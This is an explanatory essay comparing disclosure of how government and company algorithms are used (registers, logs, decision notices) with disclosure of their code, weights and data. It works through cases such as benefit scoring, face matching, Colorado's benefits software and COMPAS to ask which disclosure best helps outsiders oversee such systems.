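# Disclosing how AI is used or how it works: which helps outsiders oversee it

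## What can be disclosed about an AI system, and what oversight requires

Algorithmic transparency means giving people outside an organisation information about the automated systems it runs. Governments use such systems to choose which benefit claims to check and which tax returns to audit, and to allocate school places. Companies use them to approve loans and sift job applicants. AI systems here include both those that follow rules written by a programmer and those that follow rules a computer derived from past cases. An outsider is anyone who neither built nor runs the system, including the people it affects, journalists, researchers, campaign groups, courts and regulators.

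An organisation can disclose how it uses an AI system or how the system works. Usage disclosure covers where the organisation deploys the system, for what purpose, on whom, and what the system did there. Disclosure of the internals covers whatever makes the system produce its outputs, such as its source code or the data behind it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, the worst result on any of its indicators. The dispute is over which kind of disclosure does more to help outsiders find a harmful system, prove the harm and get the system stopped.

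### Four tasks, and who performs them

Oversight involves four tasks. Discovery means learning that a system exists. Detection means noticing that it does harm. Proof means showing what caused the harm, clearly enough to convince someone with power over the system. Remedy means forcing a change to one decision or to the system itself. The tasks do not always happen in this order. For example, a claimant who loses a benefit may notice the harm long before learning that software played a part.

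Different outsiders are good at different tasks. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use the scholar Mark Bovens's list of those to whom a decision-maker may owe an account: elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society and individuals. Watchdogs, meaning the newsrooms, campaign groups and audit offices that examine systems on the public's behalf, do most of the work of discovering systems. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded 55 government tools on its own list by 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Affected people detect harm in their own cases, while researchers and journalists can detect a pattern if they have data on many cases. Proving harm often requires a technical expert or a body with powers of inspection, meaning that it can examine a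 system under legal or contractual access, whether or not anyone publishes the findings. Courts, regulators and legislators supply the remedy. Hardly any outsider can do all four tasks, so outsiders have to share evidence with one another, and Cobbe and colleagues stress that a court may need a different kind and format of information from an auditor or a citizen.

This example of a hypothetical city shows how much each form of disclosure contributes to oversight. The city uses a system that scores 10,000 benefit claimants, 5,000 in each of two groups, on how likely their claim is to contain an error. The system flags 1,000 claims, and staff check each one while the city withholds payment.

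| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants scored | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 700 (14%) | 300 (6%) |
| Errors confirmed | 70 | 60 |
| Share of flags that were right | 10% | 20% |
| Flagged with no error | 630 | 240 |

Members of group A are more than twice as likely to lose payment temporarily. Group A might make more errors, but the checks count against this explanation, because a flag in group A is right only half as often as one in group B. If flags in group A were right as often as those in group B, the city would have found the same 70 errors with 350 flags. This is not proof, because nobody checked the 9,000 claimants without a flag, so the true number of errors in each group is unknown. A single cut-off can also produce unequal success rates if one group's scores cluster just above it and the other's lie well above it. The table still gives strong grounds for suspecting a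 misaligned deployment, meaning a system in use that pursues or produces something other than what its operator, or the law it applies, intends. Here the city wanted to find errors, but the system may be picking out members of group A instead.

### What usage disclosure would reveal

A register, which some governments call an inventory, is a public list of the AI systems or algorithms an organisation uses, with a short entry on each. Templates vary widely. Das and Guha (2026) compared national and international templates in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* and found that only the system's name and the responsible organisation appeared in all of them. The city's entry might read: "Benefit review tool, Welfare Department, ranks claims for checking by staff." A journalist who finds it learns that the system exists and whom to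 ask. The entry supports discovery but little else, because it includes none of the figures in the table. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is fuller, with fields for the supplier, the role of human reviewers, the number of decisions, the route of appeal and some technical detail. An entry that gave the total of 1,000 flags would still not show how they were split between the groups.

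The city might also not need to write a register entry. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, report a concern that registers using the EU AI Act's definition of AI could leave out rule-based scoring. A points system in a spreadsheet can stop a payment just as a neural network can.

A deployment log records each output of a system in use, such as a score or alert, and ideally what happened afterwards. The city's log would have a row for every claimant, with the date, the score, any flag, and the result of the check. An outsider who could match the rows to the two groups could compute the whole table. This is the fullest form of detection. It is also part of proof, because the log would establish the size of the disparity, though not its cause.

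Much depends on the last column, which records whether a later check confirmed the output. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* does not expressly require this record. It requires high-risk systems, a legal category of sensitive uses, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they functioned. Without a record of later checks, the city's log would still contain the 700 and the 300 but not the 70 and the 60, and the city could answer every complaint by saying that group A makes more errors. The public may not see the log either. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations that deploy high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but it lists no general duty to show them to the public.

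The third form, the decision notice, tells a person that an automated system played a part in a decision about them. Article 26 requires one for many high-risk systems. According to a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also give the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation. These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which makes the change, is in force.

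Suppose the city writes to the 1,000 people it flagged. The letters allow discovery by people who would never look at a register. They also allow a kind of detection by the 870 whose claims were in order, since each can connect a lost payment with a mistaken flag. But each recipient sees only their own letter, so nobody will notice the disparity unless someone, such as a campaign group, collects enough letters to compare.

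### What the internals would reveal

An AI system's internals are its source code (the instructions that programmers write), weights (the numbers a machine-learning model learns in training, which determine its outputs), training data (the past cases it learns from) and technical documentation. How much an outsider can learn from the code depends on whether people wrote the decision rule or a computer learned it.

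If the system is a written rule, the city's code might add 30 points for a change of address in the past year and 20 for income that varies from month to month, then flag any claimant who reaches 50. Anyone who can read the code, or find someone to explain it, can work out a claimant's score by hand. If members of group A rent on short leases and move often, the reader has found a likely cause of the disparity and most of the evidence needed to prove it.

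In the learned version, the same file has instructions to load several thousand past investigations, fit a model that predicts which ended in a confirmed error, score the new claims and flag those above a cut-off. It contains nothing about addresses or incomes. Two cities could run identical code on different past cases and flag different people. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that source code for machine learning shows the method but not the decision rule, which emerges from the data.

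The trained model contains the rule, but as a mass of numbers that nobody can simply read. An expert with the weights and enough code to run them would instead test the model on pairs of made-up claimants who differ in only one respect, such as a change of address, and compare their scores. This can establish which factors drive the flags. The training data may then show why the model learned the pattern, for example because past investigators spent most of their time in group A's neighbourhoods. Together, the tests and the training data are the best evidence of cause in the learned case, but they are less useful for detection. The weights do not contain the 70 and the 60, which came from checks carried out after training, and an expert without real claims to run through the model can only guess at the 700 and the 300.

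Many tools combine written rules with machine-learning models. The UK government illustrates its standard with a fictional council that uses written admissions rules to allocate school places. One input to those rules is a travel time estimated by a supplier's neural network. A parent could check the rule on siblings against the published policy, but would have to trust the travel time estimate.

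Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that learned systems can be understood, and the 2016 article had already observed that deploying a system nobody can interpret is a design choice. Disclosing a system's internals has two harder limits. First, as Kroll and colleagues point out, people can doubt whether the disclosed rule was the one applied to them. The city's published code is not evidence of which version staff ran in March, but a log with version numbers would be. Second, as Cobbe and colleagues emphasise, problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose people give it or the assumptions they make when using it. If the city's staff checked group A's claims less carefully and missed errors there, the 70 would be too low, and the code and weights would not show it.

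Technical documentation is easier to read than any of this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the AI Act requires it to include: the system's general logic, what it optimises for, where the training data came from, signed test reports, and accuracy for specific groups of people. For the learned version of the city's system, a few honest pages of this would help most outsiders more than the code. The weakness is that the system's maker writes them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines this problem in the factsheets vendors fill in about AI they offer to American local governments.

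### Borderline items

Test results describe a system's behaviour, such as its accuracy or fairness, without showing its internals. If the city published only that 13% of its flags were right, the figure would be true but would hide the gap between groups, from 10% to 20%. Results broken down by group would help outsiders detect problems almost as well as the log, provided they trust the tester and the choice of measure. The choice of measure can decide whether a system passes. In the British example, the fictional council requires a parity score above 0.85 between groups in who gets their preferred school. Suppose the city adopts that threshold and defines parity as the lower rate divided by the higher. It fails if parity is measured on flags, where it scores 6/14, or 0.43, but passes if parity is measured on the favourable outcome, going unflagged, where it scores 86/94, or 0.91.

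An impact assessment is an organisation's own account, usually written before deployment, of whom a system could harm and how the organisation will address the risk. Canada requires its federal departments to produce one, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. An assessment may cover both how the system is used, including whom it affects, and how it works, including what data it uses. In the city's case, it could help to show that officials foresaw the danger to group A, but not that the harm occurred.

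A statement of reasons explains a decision in enough detail for the person to contest it, whereas a decision notice discloses only that automation was used. For example, a statement might read, "We selected your claim because you changed address in the past year and your monthly income varied." The claimant can then reply that the change of address was a clerical error. This supports proof and remedy in a single case but does not reveal the disparity between the groups.

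### What the law lets an outsider demand

Few of these items reach outsiders unless somebody asks. A freedom-of-information request is a legal demand for records held by a public body, which may refuse only on listed grounds. The British law lets anyone ask without giving a reason and covers records a contractor holds on the authority's behalf, according to *What is the FOI Act and are we covered?* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator. It does not cover the requester's own personal data, for which there is a separate procedure. The main restriction is that the authority need only supply recorded information it already holds. Under the ICO's *Determining whether we hold information*, this includes figures that staff can extract from a database with a query. A journalist who asked the city for flags and confirmed errors by group would therefore have a good case if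 the log contained those fields, subject to the usual exemptions. If it did not, the request would fail. The ICO gives the example of a person who asked for the make and model of the tape measure used on a planning visit. The council had its tape measures to hand, but it did not hold the requested information because it had never recorded which one was used.

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions and provides a remedy, which freedom of information lacks. In England, a court conducting judicial review asks whether a decision was lawful, and according to the barristers at FTB Chambers, it can quash an unlawful one and have the body decide again. Brasted, Marlow and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, list among the grounds for review that the body acted outside its powers, misunderstood the law or used a power for an improper purpose. A claimant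 needs evidence to argue any of these, but according to HSF Kramer's *The provision of reasons by public bodies* (2012), the common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, only exceptions, such as when a decision looks aberrant or justice requires an explanation. In the United States, Deeks (2019) argues that judges reviewing an agency's reasons for an algorithmic decision should insist on some explanation of the algorithm. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, doubts that public law suits such decisions. In a passage quoted by Local Government Lawyer, it says that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that judicial review is "not well-suited" to automated decisions. A member of group A who wins in court gets a fresh decision, but the other 629 whom the city flagged without cause benefit only if the ruling, or the embarrassment, leads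 the city to change the system.

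## The case for disclosing where and how AI is used

To use any of these legal routes, an outsider must first suspect that there is a system to ask about, so supporters of usage disclosure want organisations to publish which systems they run. Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to do this on 28 September 2020, when they launched public registers listing eight systems between them. *Public AI Registers* (2020), a white paper by Meeri Haataja, Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio that the City of Amsterdam summarises, explains the idea. Haataja headed Saidot, the Finnish company that developed the registers, and van de Fliert was an innovation officer in Amsterdam.

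Haataja and colleagues base their argument more on democracy than on technology. Citizens have the right to inspect and criticise how officials use public authority, and they should keep it when officials delegate some of that work to an algorithm. Everyone should therefore have understandable, up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives and the grounds for algorithmic decisions. Haataja and colleagues want a register to document the choices and assumptions people made at each stage of an algorithm's life, from development to dismantling. It would cover eight things: the algorithm's purpose and effects, who is accountable for it, the datasets it uses, how it processes them, safeguards against discrimination, human oversight, risks and how officials reduce them, and how officials can explain its results. Some of these items concern how a system works internally, and Amsterdam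 linked to a system's code where it could, but most concern what the system is for and who is responsible for it.

Other writers have strengthened the case, which now rests on four premises. People cannot question a system they do not know exists. The harm a model does depends on how it is used, so the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. People without technical training can understand information about how AI is used. Organisations can publish this information without revealing trade secrets, which makes disclosure practical for thousands of systems.

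### Knowing that a system exists

In *Beyond the "Black Box"*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Murad (2021) observes that citizens often don't know about the systems that help decide their access to benefits or influence how police treat them. Information about these systems tends to come out only after something has gone wrong, often because a public interest group exposed it, and by then a system may have been making the same mistake for years.

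Someone who loses a benefit can appeal without knowing that software was involved, but the appeal will be about their own file, such as a missing payslip or a wrong date. They have no reason to ask how the city picked them out, and the official who hears the appeal may not know. A freedom-of-information request has a similar weakness, since the requester must describe records without knowing whether they exist. A register shifts the burden of identifying these systems to the organisation, which is much better placed to know what it runs.

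The philosopher Luciano Floridi thought registers could do good even if nobody read them. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, an editorial on the two cities' launch, Floridi (2020) wrote that the possibility of someone watching is enough to improve decisions about what to do with AI in the first place. Ger Baron, then Amsterdam's chief technology officer, similarly told the technology news site Silicon Canals that publication "forces us to apply a certain level of hygiene in our code." The effect presumably fades if officials learn that nobody looks, or that nothing happens when somebody does. Floridi also doubted that openness was enough to build trust, and he wanted public feedback to have "real teeth" and residents to help design services before a city adopts them.

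The first premise is hard to dispute, but it covers only discovery, not the detection or proof of harm.

### Why the use matters

According to Peljto and colleagues, Murad also argues that organisations should disclose information about the whole decision-making system, not just the algorithm in a narrow technical sense. She calls what an organisation discloses information about the "unit of disclosure". In the earlier example of the city that checks benefit claims, the whole system would include the staff who act on a flag and the rule that payment stops during a check. If the city dropped that rule, most of the harm to wrongly flagged claimants would disappear, even if the scoring model stayed the same.

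The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* is close to Murad's view. It covers "algorithmic tools", each of which may contain several models, and whether the standard applies depends partly on the use case. *AI Model Registries* (2024) instead proposes disclosure by model, with developers reporting their frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to a government database before releasing them. A single entry could describe a model that thousands of organisations use for unrelated purposes.

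In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan applied the argument about use to chatbots and image generators. They listed questions that nobody outside the companies could answer, such as how many people had used a chatbot to diagnose an illness and how often it had misled them. Researchers cannot answer these questions by testing a model in a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the European Union's draft AI Act contained about a dozen transparency measures for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind such products, and that none concerned usage.

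Kapoor and Narayanan propose that AI companies publish regular reports modelled on those of social media companies. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the category, explain how it detects cases and state how often they occurred. It would also describe its safeguards, how well they work and how it enforced its rules when users broke them.

Face matching is a good test of the second premise, because people use it both to unlock phones and to search for suspects. The software converts each image of a face into numbers, scores how alike two faces are, and counts them as a match if the score is above a cut-off. Suppose a model with a fixed cut-off wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. On a phone, it compares the face of whoever is holding the device with the owner's, so a thief who tries once has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in.

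Suppose that police connect the same model to a street camera and compare 50,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people. That makes 50 million comparisons, so at the same error rate as before, the police should expect about 50 false matches. If five people on the watchlist also walk past and the system catches all of them, 50 of the 55 alerts, or 91%, will point to the wrong person.

The consequences differ too. A phone owner chose to enrol their face and can type a passcode if the match fails, but a passer-by may not know about the camera, and the police could stop them after a false match. SHARE Foundation (2024), a Serbian digital rights group, defines biometric mass surveillance by its use, as capturing or processing several people's biometric features at once when any of them might be unaware of it. This generally excludes unlocking one's own phone. The privacy group Big Brother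 Watch (2026) responded to a UK Home Office consultation on a legal framework for police facial recognition. The consultation asked which organisations the law should cover, when they may use the technology and who should authorise it, and inspecting the model's weights would not answer those questions.

The example supports the second premise, but not every conclusion someone might draw from it. If the model confuses faces from one ethnic group more often than others, the phone and the police camera will both make those errors, and a description of the use will not reveal the problem. The model therefore helps determine who bears the errors, even though the use determines how many there are and how serious they are. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI can also harm users who did nothing to invite it, as when the Lensa app produced sexualised images and nudes from ordinary selfies that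 women uploaded. They claim only that harm has at least as much to do with how people use AI as with the model itself, which is the more defensible version of the premise.

The example also shows how detailed disclosures about AI use need to be. A register entry reading "face matching, used by police" would leave out nearly everything that made the second case worse than the first. An outsider would need to know the size of the watchlist, how people get onto it, how many faces the police scan and what officers do after an alert.

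### Plain language, trade secrets and scale

Amsterdam's first entries covered parking checks, reports of problems in public spaces, and an algorithm that helped staff prioritise reports of possible fraud in holiday rentals. A tenants' adviser can understand the last of these without knowing any statistics, and may know things the engineers do not, such as which neighbourhoods produce malicious reports. The best argument for the third premise is that plain descriptions bring in people who know the setting and can recognise many harms more easily because of it.

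The registers' sponsors did not expect a mass readership, however. Baron told Silicon Canals that thousands of people in Amsterdam worked in technology and would understand. Readers will still need help interpreting error rates or a description of training data. The premise holds for a system's purpose and consequences, but less so for the figures needed to judge it.

In late 2019 Amsterdam began working with outside experts on standard contract terms for buying algorithmic systems. According to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the terms separate the information needed for accountability from what a company may reasonably want to protect as a trade secret. Suppliers must always provide "procedural" information, which covers the system's purpose, how they developed it, the data they used and what they did about bias. The city can use this to inform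 the public, and suppliers can provide it without showing competitors how to copy the product. Unless the city is buying open-source software, suppliers have to provide "technical" information, such as source code, only for an audit or when the city needs it to explain a decision. For relevant products, they must also help the city tell a citizen which factors led to a result and what would have changed it.

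The fourth premise is weaker for AI companies, because records of what people do with a chatbot are commercially valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that publishing usage data might help rivals build competing apps. They reply that the market is too concentrated, so consumers would gain even if individual companies did not. That is a reason to override the companies' interest, but it doesn't show that disclosure would do them no harm.

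Describing a system in a form takes much less work than having experts examine its code, so usage disclosure can cover many more systems. Floridi saw this potential when the registers had only eight entries, and thought other cities could easily copy the approach and learn from one another. Amsterdam's register has since become part of a Dutch national one, which lists over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries, although some systems appear more than once. Organisations can clearly publish many descriptions, though these counts don't measure how good the descriptions are.

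Reports on chatbots scale for a different reason. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a company can estimate how often a harm occurs from a small sample of conversations. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find bad medical advice in 50, or 0.5%. The true rate is then probably between about 0.36% and 0.64%, whether the company handled ten million conversations or ten billion. Sampling works badly for rare harms, since a problem that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in a sample of that size. Software can narrow the search, for example by picking out conversations on medical topics so that experts can judge the answers. A company can't sample or search conversations when people run an open model on their own computers, so Kapoor and Narayanan would put the duty to report on companies that host such models for others.

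### Who decides what to list

The main objection is that the organisation making the disclosure chooses what to include. It can omit the system most likely to embarrass it and describe the others favourably. At the launch, Haataja acknowledged to the newsletter The Batch, in *Transparency for smart cities*, that agencies were taking part voluntarily. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, replying to Floridi, argued that the two cities had left out their most sensitive uses of AI. An organisation also has some choice in how it defines AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of over 400 systems, argues that registers help to define what counts as AI in government.

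This objection most directly challenges the first premise. A register does not help anyone discover a system missing from it, and readers may wrongly conclude that the list is complete. The objection also undermines Floridi's point about being watched, because officials who can leave a system out have little reason to fear scrutiny.

The best reply is that these are faults of voluntary disclosure, and the law can limit the discloser's choices. Kapoor and Narayanan say that policymakers must require reports if companies will not publish them. The *Model Law on the Registration of Algorithmic Decision Systems*, a draft statute from the Australian National University, would require any body that proposes to exercise public authority through such a system to register it. It would also give every person an enforceable right to inspect the entries. A broad definition of the systems covered would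 leave less room for evasion. Amsterdam's original definition included software that gives advice using data analysis or statistics, and Helsinki listed simple programs that experts might not call AI. Peljto and colleagues also cite a survey of European registers that recommends making organisations justify any field they leave blank.

Deployment logs would help check the descriptions. Suppose the city's entry describes a tool that only ranks claims for staff to review, but the log records that payment stopped automatically after every flag. A regulator with access to the log could show that the entry was false. For chatbots, Kapoor and Narayanan's requirement to publish definitions has a similar purpose. A company could still report very little hate speech by defining it narrowly, but readers could see how it had done so.

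Penalties would give organisations a reason to comply, provided that someone is likely to find the omissions. Outsiders can help by keeping their own lists, as the Public Law Project does in Britain. In Slovenia, the campaign group Danes je nov dan built its own register of AI in public institutions, which it describes in EDRi's *A new registry empowers the Slovenian public* (2024). If a system appears on a campaigners' list but not on the official one, the omission is embarrassing for the organisation, and where registration is compulsory it is also evidence of a breach.

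The objection also applies to disclosure of the internals, since a company can choose which documents to release and how to describe its training data. In a brief defending a California law on training data, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that AI companies should not decide what the public learns about them. Kapoor and Narayanan see a place for both kinds of disclosure. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which they later wrote with Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, proposes that developers report both how they build their models and how people deploy them.

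A legal duty to register AI systems does not help outsiders when the law keeps the entries secret. The EU AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a section closed to the public. A police system that checks passers-by against a watchlist would therefore be on record, but those passers-by could not look it up.

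## The case for disclosing how the system works

Even a complete and honest register can be wrong, because officials can describe only what they believe a system does. Supporters of disclosing the internals want outsiders to be able to check that belief against the system itself. They argue that when software makes decisions, the rule in its code is the one applied to people, even if it differs from the statute. They also argue that a description can't be verified from its own text, and that some errors come to light only when someone compares the rule in the software with the law.

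### The code as the applied rule

The first premise comes mostly from the law professor Danielle Citron. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she studied the software that American states use to decide claims for public benefits. The meaning of regulations often changes when programmers turn them into code. For example, federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. If a programmer codes only the three-month limit, the software will apply a stricter rule than the one Congress passed.

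Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some rules gave benefits to people who did not qualify, such as food stamps to students who worked less than the 20 hours a week that federal law required. In all, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

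Citron argues that these programmers were in effect making new law without the usual safeguards. An American agency that wants to change such a rule usually has to publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to them. A programmer can change the rule for everyone without anyone outside the office knowing. Texas refused a request for the data model behind its benefits software, and the state's attorney general agreed that releasing it would reveal confidential information about clients. Citron replies that the rules contain no personal details.

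The premise is strongest where staff cannot override the software. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law allowed such applications, but staff could not accept them because the form was the only way to apply. In Colorado, by contrast, staff sometimes entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors. Decisions there depended on both the code and any workarounds the caseworker used, which someone reading only the code would have missed.

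Two European campaign groups argue for public access to the source code of government software. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), in *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, points out that public software affects people whether or not they use it. It wants governments to release this software under licences that let anyone run, study, share and change it. Of these freedoms, oversight mainly needs the freedom to study. Civio, a Madrid non-profit, argues in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that without access to the code, nobody can audit public algorithms, find their errors or prevent abuse. In 2025 it won a Supreme Court order for the code of Spain's electricity-subsidy software.

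### Why a description is not enough

An official in Colorado could in good faith have written in a register that the system "applies state and federal eligibility rules". Penalties for false entries would not have helped, because the official would not have known the entry was false.

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, applies the second premise to companies. Google owns YouTube, and YouTube does well in Google's video search results. Google's defenders attribute this to honest judgments of quality, while its critics attribute it to self-interest. Pasquale says that outsiders cannot tell who is right as long as the ranking method is secret. He contrasts such systems with a car engine, because drivers who know nothing about engines can still judge whether the car gets them where they are going. Someone whom a secret score marks as a poor job prospect cannot check the score this way,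 because nobody finds out how they would have done in the job.

Outsiders who try to infer a hidden rule from its outputs may get the cause wrong. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The newsroom ProPublica fitted its own statistical model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that a model can imitate another's outputs while using different information. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce the pattern. Her objection is about what caused the scores and does not address whether they were unequal across groups.

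Rudin has the same worry about software meant to explain a complicated model by imitating it. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading the explanation cannot tell which ones are wrong.

The second premise therefore shows that a description needs an independent check, but not that the check must be the code, because a deployment log could also expose a false description. However, a log records outcomes, and an outcome can look lawful even when the rule that produced it is unlawful.

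### A missing answer

Suppose a country gives a heating grant to everyone aged 66 or over with savings below €20,000. If an applicant leaves out the figure for savings, the law tells officials to ask for it. The software applies this rule instead:

```
If savings is blank, set savings to 99,999.
If age is at least 66 and savings is below 20,000, approve.
Otherwise, refuse.
```

The programmer filled the empty field with 99,999, meaning only to mark the number as missing. Three applicants, all aged 70, illustrate the effect.

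| Applicant | Savings entered | Result under the law | Result under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €5,000 | Approve | Approve |
| Ben | €30,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Carla | Blank | Ask for the figure | Refuse |

Carla left the field blank because she has no savings, and the software refuses her for having too much. A register entry reading "checks age and savings against the legal limits" would be accurate for Ana and Ben. A log that recorded only the decision and the reason would list Carla alongside Ben, as someone over the limit. A statement of reasons would help her more, since she knows she does not have €20,000. But she and the official who corrects her file might both assume someone had made a typing error. Anyone who compares the first line of the code with the law can see the real mistake and that it affects every applicant who leaves the field blank.

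The third premise goes too far if it means that this comparison requires reading the code. A tester who submitted a form without a savings figure would get the same refusal. But the tester would have to know to try that. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and a wrong rule may affect only a few of them. A tester who reads the code can see which combinations get special treatment. Citron wants governments to publish the source code and also to run invented cases, written by independent policy experts, through the system before launch and after every change of policy.

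Colorado's experience supports this weaker version of the premise, because outsiders detected the harm from its effects, but people with access to the rules found the causes. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. These figures showed that something was wrong but not which rules were to blame. The scale of the failure and the lawsuits that followed forced officials to search for the faulty rules. Citron asked for the tables containing the rules but received only the programmers' notes on their corrections, which are her main evidence of what had gone wrong.

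The rule also took a long time to correct after the cause was known. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the programmers' note correcting the rule dates from March 2007. Citron suspects that the wrong rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic. Publishing the code would matter most for less severe errors, which do not produce enough complaints to force an official search.

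### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is not enough to make a system accountable, because outsiders may learn little from it. They also argue that publication is not necessary, because there are other ways to show that a system follows its rules.

Publishing code lets people inspect it but does not ensure that anyone competent will, and even experts miss errors in code they can read. Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed most internet users, came from a common programming mistake in open-source software. It went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it too.

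Code reveals even less about a learned model, whose decision rule lies in its weights. Some of these models also update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is out of date as soon as it appears. According to an LSE blog post about Pasquale's book, one reviewer doubted that transparency could work at all for companies such as Google, since even insiders cannot control the effects of their algorithms. Campaigns for transparency have also partly shifted away from disclosing source code and data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*.

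Besides the doubt over which version an agency ran, Kroll and colleagues point out that the same line of code can behave differently depending on the other software on the machine, and that someone can rewrite a log afterwards. Lotteries, such as the one the US State Department uses to allocate some visas, are especially hard to check. An official could rerun a computerised draw until a favoured name came up, without changing the published code.

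Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing code is unnecessary because cryptography offers another way to check decisions. Before making any decisions, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment to its program. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the program, but it also lets outsiders detect whether the agency later substitutes a different one. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing the information behind it, can then show that a particular decision came from the committed program. Outsiders would know that the agency had chosen its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity.

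As they acknowledge, procedural regularity does not make the rule a good one. The heating-grant software would pass, because it treats everyone who leaves the savings field blank in the same unlawful way. To catch the error without publishing the code, someone would have to write a precise requirement, such as that the software may refuse a person over savings only if they entered €20,000 or more. Programmers could then check mathematically whether the program meets this requirement for every possible form, and they would find that it does not. Source code is therefore not strictly necessary, but this method works only if someone foresees the kind of error to look for, while a reader of the code may find one that nobody foresaw.

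### Asking for more than the code

If code alone is not enough, supporters of disclosure can also ask for the trained model, its training data and its documents. Kroll and colleagues' own account of testing supports this. In black-box testing, the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while in white-box testing the tester can also see how the system works and use that knowledge to choose better tests. White-box testing is more powerful because it allows every black-box test and others besides. If a system keeps learning, the operator would have to save a copy of each version so that the one that made a disputed decision could be examined later.

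Cryptographic commitments can also help when the agency does publish its code. An inspector can check that the published version matches the sealed one, then run a claimant's details through it to see whether it produces the same decision. If the system uses random numbers, the agency must fix them in a way that nobody can manipulate and the inspector can repeat. Kroll and colleagues stress that agencies need to design systems for such checks from the start. They accept that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

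Rudin would avoid much of the difficulty by using simpler models. She distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that a company keeps secret. Disclosure helps only with the second kind. COMPAS seems to be the second kind, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner released it.

Her alternative is a model made of three rules, which a computer learned from data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On the Broward County data it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of those entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least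 one mistake. A defendant could check the three rules by hand. They could also object that the first rule predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, which would be hard to spot in a complicated score.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should ban black-box models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable models for the same task, so that others could judge whether a black box was justified. She argues that complicated models often have no real advantage when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or past offences. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the larger gains came from understanding the models well enough to correct the data. Her case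 is weaker for images, where complicated models perform much better and it is harder to say what would make a model interpretable. Building a good simple model also takes expertise that many organisations lack.

All this material costs money to examine. A systems analyst told Citron that deciphering Colorado's code would have been slow and expensive even if the state had published it. American courts decide how elaborate a hearing must be partly by weighing its cost against the value of a more accurate decision, so Citron expects them to refuse to pay for experts. She thinks they miscalculate, because correcting software once corrects every later case. A $50,000 expert looks absurd when the claimant has $2,000 at stake, but if the same error affects 1,000 people, the expense is $50 per person.

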